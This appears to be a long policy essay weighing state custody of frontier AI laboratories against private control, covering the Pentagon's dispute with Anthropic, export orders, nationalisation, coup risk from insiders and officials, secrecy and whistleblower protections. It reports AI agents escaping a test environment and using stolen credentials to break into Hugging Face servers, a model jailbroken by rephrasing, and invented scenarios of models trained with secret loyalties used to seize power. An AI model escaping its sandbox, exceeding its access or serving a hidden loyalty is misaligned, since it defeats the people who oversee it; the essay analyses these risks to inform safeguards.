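The government's case amounted to a fear of sabotage by insiders. The law Hegseth cited covers adversaries who might subvert a military system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception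 to one of its limits, an arrangement to which an army has an obvious reason to object.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a more moderate version of the argument. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

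Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence for the sabotage theory. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot see, alter or switch off the military's copy. Updating Claude means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the statute.

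She was slightly less convincing about the danger in general. Tests before deployment may well miss a backdoor, for the reasons Banerjee and Aarne give, and a company that hid one during training does not need access to the delivered model. But the government conceded that this is true of every developer's models. It is a reason to check training at all the laboratories, because excluding one leaves the rest unchecked.

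The government won a second case, under a different law on the security of federal purchases. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, weighing the harm to "a single private company" against the needs of the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

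On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, when the case was still open, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

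Even a complete victory would give the Pentagon very little custody of Anthropic's models. It could refuse to buy Claude, but it would gain no say over how Anthropic trains its models or who can access the weights. Losing military contracts would hardly stop a chief executive who was planning to turn a model against the government.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how quickly the government can restrict access to AI models. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic Halts Foreign Access To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

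Officials were worried about "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safety limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that Fable would give out information about software flaws if a user simply rephrased the question. Amazon's researchers took the finding to the White House. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that the government had spent the following two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

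Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding about minor flaws, and said other companies' models had them too. It did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe release, but wanted that power to come from a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Export law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The department has often done this to keep chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. It also notes that nobody had explained why Anthropic was singled out, which led some to suspect a connection with the Pentagon dispute.

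Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether there was any export to license. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as shipping it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable through the internet receives only answers to their questions and never sees the weights or the code. Under the Commerce Department's own 2016 rule, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce's best reply would be that foreign rivals can train their own models on the answers, as Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing. But the regulations exclude the finished form of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backwards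 from it to the original code.

The essay accepts, however, that giving an employee direct access to the weights probably is a release, because the weights are the technology. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for foreign engineers with access to the weights and weakest for the millions of customers without it. A narrower letter might have survived in court, but it would have fallen hardest on the researchers a laboratory most needs, without any attempt to find out which of them was disloyal.

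A customer sued on June 23, but no court had ruled by June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days after it began, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A few weeks under such a requirement can be very expensive for a company that depends on new models, even if it would have won in court. An official with a weak legal case can still get most of what he wants if the company cannot afford to wait for a ruling.

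### Control without ownership

Some AI governance researchers think the government will never need to nationalise a laboratory in the ordinary sense. They expect its control to grow through small measures such as contracts, reporting duties, security standards and seats on boards, a process they call soft nationalisation. Officials would add more of these measures as they became more worried, and would take ownership only as a last resort.

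The reasoning is that the government can control a laboratory without owning it, and that it mostly wants control over particular uses. It cares much more about hacking, weapons and what reaches China than about who runs a homework assistant. Buying a whole company to control a small part of its work would be expensive and would go against a long American preference for private competition.

The best objection is that this treats AI too much like other industries. If officials came to believe that a company was months away from superintelligence, cost, custom or a difficult lawsuit might not deter them. jhallard's essay assumes that the government will change the rules when the stakes are high enough. So the disagreement is largely over how alarmed officials will become, and how suddenly.

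Events in 2026 support part of the thesis. Within about six months, the government banned a company from federal work, restricted two of its models, set up voluntary testing and offered help with vetting staff, all without taking ownership. However, the measures did not build on one another as the thesis would suggest. They look more like a series of disputes, each settled separately, than a plan. A judge struck down part of the ban, the Commerce Department withdrew its letter, and agencies were discussing the use of Mythos while government lawyers were calling its maker a threat.

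Government shareholding, which Thierer opposes, is an intermediate step with two recent models. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic would have cost at least $130 billion at its first-day price, and would not have let officials block any of the chief executive's decisions. The second model is U.S. Steel, in which the government obtained a "golden share" when a Japanese company bought it in 2025. The share gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

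A government could hold a golden share in a laboratory that carries a veto over moving the weights or changing who may alter them. This would protect against a rogue leader at almost no cost. A large ordinary stake might be worse than none, because officials whose budget depended on the company's profits would have a reason not to delay its next model.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would let the government veto training runs it judged too risky, without owning any shares in the laboratory. All frontier laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept independent evaluators inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

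The evaluators may matter more than the veto in guarding against rogue insiders. An evaluator who works in the building, can read the training records and does not answer to the chief executive might notice a hidden loyalty or a model that a few people are keeping to themselves. A veto on training comes too late if the dangerous model already exists. The waiting period would help a little by giving the evaluators time to examine a model before it shaped its successor.

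Amodei has an obvious interest in a law, since it would bind his rivals too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The rules could still be good even if that is true. Anthropic would also be giving the government a power that officials had already tried to use against it.

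How well such a law worked would depend on who ran it. In 2026 the administration removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, after four days. Evaluators who could be removed as easily could lose their jobs for an unwelcome finding, and a laboratory with friends in the White House could try to get them fired. Congress would have trouble preventing this, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, from dismissal by the president.

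### Whether a seized laboratory would keep working

If the government won in court and paid for the laboratory, it would have the weights, the chips and the buildings, but the staff could still resign because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Congress could conscript researchers into the armed forces, but it could not force them to come up with good ideas.

Steel mills were easier for a government to run, because how to make steel was no secret and one mill worked much like another. According to jhallard, frontier laboratories have no dependable recipe. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, large training runs disappoint and need careful analysis, and much of what people know about the system has never been written down. Success depends on a small number of researchers. The essay suggests that one at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the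 75th, and that Meta spent tens of millions of dollars on individual recruits without regaining a place among the leaders.

These people are unusually hard to hold on to. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, and some have left a laboratory on principle before, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. jhallard imagines what might happen if the government coerced such a company step by step:

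1. Officials force the laboratory to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but take twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise.
3. Investors begin to worry about political risk, and the laboratory struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered.
4. The government guarantees its debts, and in return demands board seats, clearances and more classified work.
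5. Progress slows, customers leave, and the government controls a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

The mechanism is believable, but the story is invented, and its third step has since been partly tested. The government did nearly everything it could to make Anthropic look like a political risk, and nine months later investors bought its shares in the largest flotation on record. The company's refusal to give way may have reassured them. It also meant that employees who would have resigned if the company had given in never had to make that decision.

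OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is better evidence of how staff might react to a takeover, since most of them threatened to leave within days of a leadership change they had not chosen. A smaller sign came in March 2026, when employees of OpenAI and Google filed an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers competed with it for the same contracts. The signers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

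Pay would also be a problem. The main federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000. The government could avoid that limit by leaving the staff employed by a contractor, as it does at the nuclear weapons laboratories, but it would still have to replace the shares that make up much of a researcher's income. Paying a fair price for the company could make it harder to keep staff. If 5,000 employees held a tenth of a company worth $1.8 trillion, a buyout would give them an average of $36 million each and remove one of their main reasons to keep working.

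How much the departures would matter depends on what custody is for. To keep an existing model away from thieves and plotters, the government needs guards and enough engineers to run the machines, but not the inventors. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, as in most proposals for a national project, losing the inventors could defeat the purpose. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, and a badly handled takeover could use up most of it.

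Supporters of custody can reply that automation will make the staff dispensable. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. If that succeeds, the know-how that researchers now carry will be held in models, code and records, all of which a government can seize. A resignation would then do little harm to the project.

This is a serious argument, and it gets stronger every year. In late 2026, though, people still chose most of the research directions and judged the results, so a takeover then would have needed many of them to stay. An automated workforce might not cooperate either. In jhallard's scenario, the model refuses some of the military's requests because its developers trained it to, and changing that takes someone who understands how they trained it.

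A government that waited until AI research was fully automated could take over a laboratory without worrying much about which staff resigned. But it would then rely on AI models that the former staff had trained to do the research, and few people would be left who could check whether a former employee had given those models a secret loyalty.

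## How custody moves the insider risk into government

A laboratory in state custody would still have insiders. Most of the engineers would stay, and officials would join them: the project's director, the generals who use its models, the ministers or cabinet secretaries who oversee it, and the president or prime minister. The central objection to custody is that it gives these officials new access, so they too might go rogue.

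### Insiders whom nobody vets

In the United States, vetting gets lighter towards the top. An engineer on a national project would face a full investigation. A general already holds a clearance, and the Senate would probably question the project's director. The president gets access by winning an election and can grant it to others. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered Top Secret clearances of up to six months for White House staff whose investigations were not finished. British ministers also see secrets because of their office, although the civil servants who brief them must be vetted.

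The exemption makes sense because a security agency that could disqualify an elected leader would have a veto over elections, which would be a worse problem than the one it solved. Protection against a rogue president therefore has to come from limits on what any president can do with the models.

In Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name company executives as the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty in a model. They add in a footnote that officials might do it too, especially if government control became so close that some officials were in effect project executives. State custody would create those jobs. A cabinet secretary who set the training schedule, allocated the chips and decided who could query the newest model would have the powers that make a chief executive dangerous. The secretary would also belong to a government that commands the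 police and decides what is secret. Such a job might well attract people who want power for its own sake.

Some of the paper's scenarios can begin without a plot. In one, the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival state. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In another, a popular president installs AI throughout the civil service, with orders to put his directives first and with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, which removes the people most likely to refuse an order later.

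Either scenario could happen with AI from private suppliers, but a private supplier can refuse particular uses, as Anthropic did in 2026 with two that the Pentagon intended. A state laboratory would have much less freedom to refuse.

Three other scenarios in the paper begin with a government centralising frontier AI in the name of national security:

- A project director, Dr Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every new system made secretly loyal to himself. Nobody outside the project is skilled enough to detect this. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves sends the army's own robots to surround the White House.
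- A president and a few officials keep the best hacking AI to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the military's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.
- A head of state uses an AI workforce to win landslide elections, spy on the public and prosecute his opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and takes emergency powers.

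Reeves, who starts out wanting to prevent a misuse of power, might have passed a background check. The scenarios are invented, though, and the first two require robot armies that no country has. The third is easier to believe, because elected leaders in Hungary and Venezuela have dismantled the checks on their power without advanced AI. A plotter might also need less force than expected. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that 60 soldiers carried out, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took only ten because other forces did not intervene.

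A government starts with nearly all the armed force. A rogue lab chief executive would have to overcome it, whereas a rogue president would already command much of it and could present his early steps as ordinary policy. However, officials face courts, elections and a hostile press, and coups have been very rare in established democracies. No one knows whether a president is more likely than a chief executive to plot a takeover, but he is probably better placed to succeed.

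### What disappears with the rivals

In a Forethought study of whether there should be just one Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging Western AGI projects would concentrate power in three ways.

State custody would remove competitors, who have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. Companies also compete to look trustworthy, and a project without rivals would face less pressure to prove that its models served the public rather than their makers.

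People outside the project would have weaker AI, because a monopoly can hold back its best models, whereas companies competing for customers have to sell good ones soon and at a reasonable price. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of future systems that could greatly increase what a person or an organisation can do. If the project alone had them, everyone else would be less able to resist it.

The project would also grow closer to the executive branch. The president and his senior officials have limited time, so they cannot work as closely with five companies as they could with one. The government and the AI developer are now partly separate centres of power, and a merger would make them more like a single one.

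The argument about exposure has some support. In 2026 Amazon, which builds its own models, reported the flaw in Anthropic's Fable. But that model was already on sale, and rivals can't easily test a model that a company keeps to itself, which is the kind a plotter would use. Rivals may offer more protection by having AI of similar strength, which a government could use to investigate a suspect company or defend itself.

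Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They call the study a rough research note, and their firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. A single project could be an accountable body with real checks on its power, or a monopoly run by a few friends of the president.

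They list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to stop American companies from racing one another. China might lack the chips to speed up in response to a merger, which would give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety work. Somebody might design a single project that was hard to abuse, though they had not seen a convincing plan for one.

### When a single project might still be better

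The most important reply is that state custody might reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. If that happened, it would hardly matter whether a president or a chief executive had been in charge. Companies racing each other may be afraid to stop and test a dangerous model, because a competitor could overtake them. A single government project would have no domestic competitor, and its bureaucracy might also slow development, which on this view is an advantage.

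Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) below 10%. They admit they have not modelled how this risk compares with the danger from concentrated power. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project, but only if they believed the project would use its freedom to slow down. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically very hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

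A similar reply concerns proliferation, the spread of dangerous models to criminals, terrorists and hostile states. If an ordinary criminal group could use a stolen model to make a weapon that killed millions, it might be worth accepting a higher risk of a coup to keep such models in one guarded place. This argument assumes that the government couldn't secure several laboratories well enough. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they concede that they are not security experts.

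Supporters of custody can also say that the choice between one project and several may not last. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading company might improve its models so fast that its rivals never catch up. The public would then face a private monopoly, and most people would probably prefer one whose leaders they could vote out. In its study, Forethought disputes that a monopoly is inevitable. For example, a law could limit the leader's advantage by forcing it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. This would keep several developers near the frontier, but it would also put powerful weights in more hands and give thieves more targets.

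### A comparison in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter. Suppose there are five laboratories, and each has a 2% chance every year that an insider tries to use its AI to seize power. Because the other four have similar models, and the government can turn to them for help, only 10% of attempts succeed. The chance of an attempt at one or more of the laboratories is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and a tenth of that is 0.96%. (Allowing for years with several attempts brings it to almost exactly 1%.)

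Now suppose the government merges the five laboratories into one project. Better vetting cuts the yearly chance of a staff plot from 2% at a single laboratory to 1% for the whole project, but officials add another 1%. With no rival to stop them, plotters succeed 60% of the time. The yearly risk is (1% + 1%) × 60%, or about 1.2%, so keeping the five laboratories separate is slightly safer.

| Change to the assumptions | Five laboratories | One project | Which is safer |
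|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 1.2% | Laboratories |
| Officials are half as likely to try (0.5%) | 0.96% | 0.9% | Project, just |
| Safeguards inside the project cut the success rate to 30% | 0.96% | 0.6% | Project |
| One laboratory gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter, and attempts there succeed 60% of the time | 1.2% | 1.2% | Neither |
| Officials also try to misuse the private laboratories' models (1% a year, with 20% success) | 1.16% | 1.2% | Almost level |
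| The project has as many staff as all five laboratories, so its staff risk is 5% | 0.96% | 3.6% | Laboratories |
| The government vets staff at the private laboratories too, which halves the risk at each | 0.49% | 1.2% | Laboratories |

Put generally, custody is safer when

(staff risk + official risk) × success rate < 0.96%.

At a 60% success rate, the two risks together have to stay below 1.6% a year. At a combined risk of 2%, the success rate has to stay below 48%.

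The original assumptions are generous to custody because they cut the chance of an attempt by staff by about nine-tenths, from 9.6% across five laboratories to 1% in a single project. No evidence suggests that security clearances work that well, and a merged project might need most of the five companies' employees. But the assumptions also count officials as a danger only after the merger, which makes custody look worse than it should, since a president could also misuse AI that the government had bought from a company.

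The result depends mostly on the success rates, for which nobody has data. Plotters would plausibly do better without rivals, but sixfold is a guess. Custody is more attractive if the project would have strong internal checks, or if one company is about to get far ahead of the others.

The calculation is different for theft, because a laboratory's four competitors do nothing to stop a spy from copying its weights. If half of all attempted thefts succeeded under either arrangement, and officials did not steal, the yearly risk would be 4.8% with five laboratories and 0.5% with one project. Even if the project's staff risk were 5%, its yearly risk of theft would be 2.5%, about half that of the five laboratories. But the difference comes from the assumption that vetting works, and the government could vet the staff of five companies instead.

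Under the example's original assumptions, custody adds about 0.24 percentage points of coup risk a year. If a single project reduced the chance of an AI takeover from 8% to 7%, the added coup risk would cancel that gain in about four years. If the merger made China race harder and left the chance of a takeover unchanged, there would be no gain to offset the added coup risk.

### Training AGI in secret

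A national project would almost certainly be at least partly secret, because one of its purposes would be to keep its work from China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected private laboratories to be secretive too, so his argument applies to both private and state custody.

If only a small group knows what the newest models can do, only that group can look for signs that the models are deceiving their makers. Its members will mostly be people who chose to work on the project, answer to the same managers and are in a hurry. Outside scientists might notice mistakes that the group has explained away, but they cannot study a model they do not know exists.

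Whoever trains an AGI decides whose instructions it follows, and in a secret programme a few executives and officials could make that decision for everyone. Congress and the public might not learn of it until it was too late to object. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, the leading company's AI may be working against its makers, and the public finds out only because an insider leaks a memo to the press.

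The objection that openness helps China is a good one against publishing weights or training methods, but much weaker against publishing what a model can do, what rules its developers trained it to follow, and how they tested it. Some of this would still tell an adversary when to start worrying. A government could reveal more about its AI than it does about its nuclear submarines without giving away how to build an AGI, though security officials usually prefer to classify too much.

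Secrecy would also make hidden loyalties harder to find. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and then asked teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. An outside auditor of a classified project would need the same access, but the project's leaders could refuse it on grounds of national security.

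### What cleared staff may report

People who discover wrongdoing in classified work can lawfully report it only to certain recipients. An employee of an American intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely. Most other federal employees can also take classified concerns to an inspector general, under a different law.

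Government staff who have concerns about classified AI work may not take them to a newspaper or an outside scientist. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, was trying to inform the public when she mailed a classified report on Russian election hacking to a news website. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

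The official route was severely tested in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, after taking advice from the Justice Department, did not forward it within the seven-day deadline. The inspector general then told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

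The channel worked against a sitting president, but only because one official was willing to risk his job. A complaint about a secret AI project might be easier to suppress. Any member of Congress could understand the Ukraine complaint, but a warning about a model's hidden loyalties might depend on experiments that only the project's staff could interpret.

The law also protects some warnings better than others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses a federal contractor statute that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger. An engineer who thought there was a 5% chance that a model was secretly loyal to the director would have good reason to speak up, but the warning might not meet that standard. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who wrote the paper, suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

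Retaliation is also hard to challenge. Everyone on the project would need a clearance, so revoking one would amount to dismissal. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that outside bodies should not normally second-guess clearance decisions. Much of the review stays within the executive branch.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private laboratories also discourage their staff from speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported on it.

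A more serious dispute came in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. On October 9, the day the FBI arrested the engineer accused of hiding a recorder, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

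OpenAI said the three committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

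The researchers deny this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reported that the three also feared the company's messages about the case would make colleagues afraid to disagree.

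Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. People use that setting to hide leaks, but many use it out of habit. OpenAI has not publicly specified what the three shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

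Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain. Their letter also says that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. These warnings reached the right people inside the company, but the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, and too little changed.

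The case makes it hard to argue that private ownership alone protects people who speak out. Private staff may sometimes have less legal protection than federal employees. For example, a 2025 California law protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a researcher at a non-profit.

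But much of what followed would have been impossible in a classified project. The three published a letter and argued with their former employer on social media, and members of Congress with no special clearance could take up their case. They could also look for work at a competing lab. In a secret government project, sending a model's design to Greenblatt might have been a crime, and so might publishing the letter if it described classified work. If the project had been the only one of its kind, they would have had no competitor to join.

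The phone checks also show a conflict that exists under either form of ownership. The close monitoring that Harris and Harris want for a national project might catch a spy, but it would also let the project's leaders see who was complaining about them, and to whom.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is mostly concerned with models that escape control, but several of her safeguards would also hinder a rogue leader. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever they increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with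 legal powers from Congress, would have to approve new training runs and any increase in what AI systems were allowed to do.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also suggests a dissent channel that would have to resolve complaints, not merely record them. People who complained could stay anonymous and would have a representative to argue their case.

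These arrangements would work well against a rogue engineer, or a director whose superiors were honest. They would be much less useful if the danger came from the top, because reports would go to the board and to chosen members of the executive branch. A president who wanted the model for himself would hear about its new abilities sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a plan for "internal power grabs", but she assigns it to a division of the project that also deals with foreign adversaries, and the plotter might run that division.

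Forethought proposes further safeguards aimed directly at coups. The table lists them alongside the board from Hastings-Woodhouse's paper and gives the main weakness of each.

| Safeguard | What it would achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A board that can refuse a training run | The director could not build a stronger model alone | A president might dismiss the members or ignore them |
| Several companies adapt the project's models and sell access | People outside would keep strong AI | The project could stop supplying new models |
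| Different teams write the model's rules, prepare its data and train it | One person would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty | AI systems under one leader could replace the teams |
| The legislature approves senior appointments and dismissals | A leader could not fill the project with friends | A loyal majority might approve them |
| The military buys AI from several independent developers | One corrupted model could not control all the forces | A single project would leave no independent developers |

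The last safeguard is incompatible with full centralisation. If one project has far better AI than anyone else, the armed forces will depend on that project even if several contractors build the weapons, because the contractors will use its models to design them. Audits would also depend on the project, because the only people skilled enough to check its AI would work there, and they would probably use that AI to help.

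Dividing control among the branches of government would address part of this risk. Forethought wants congressional committees and courts to oversee the project, and wants more than one part of government to have advanced AI so that the executive does not outmatch the rest. These measures would be a real obstacle to a president whose opponents controlled Congress, but a smaller one if his party controlled both houses and its members feared him more than they feared the project.

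### Whether the safeguards would bind

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly legally required to share its models loses nothing by stopping unless somebody enforces the law. By then, the project might be stronger than the enforcer.

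An AI board might not stay independent of the president. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several boards whom Congress had tried to protect from removal, including labour and trade regulators. A president would have more reason to dismiss the members of an AI board, since they could restrict his or her use of the most powerful technology in the world. The members might also give in during a war, when the president could say that a delay would lead to deaths.

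Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards but gives three reasons to build them anyway. Some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable obstacle could deter them. Removing a safeguard would also alert other people. If a president dismissed the whole board the week before a large training run, Congress and the generals would have a warning while they could still act. Finally, rival politicians all have an interest in agreeing on limits now, because nobody can be sure who will be in charge when the technology matures.

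These reasons are convincing for the early years of a project, when its leaders still need money from Congress, chips from Taiwan and the cooperation of several thousand people. They become less convincing as AI does more of the work. Forethought compares the result to the "resource curse", in which a government that lives on oil revenue has less need to please taxpayers. A government that lived on revenue from AI could ignore much opposition, including from the legislature that had funded the project.

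Leaving other developers close behind the project is a safeguard that relies less on the project's good behaviour. In one version suggested by Hadshar and Davidson, several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. An official who took over that body could stop everyone else's training runs, which would be dangerous if he also favoured one company. But he would not have the models, and the laboratories that did could use their own staff, lawyers and AI to resist him.
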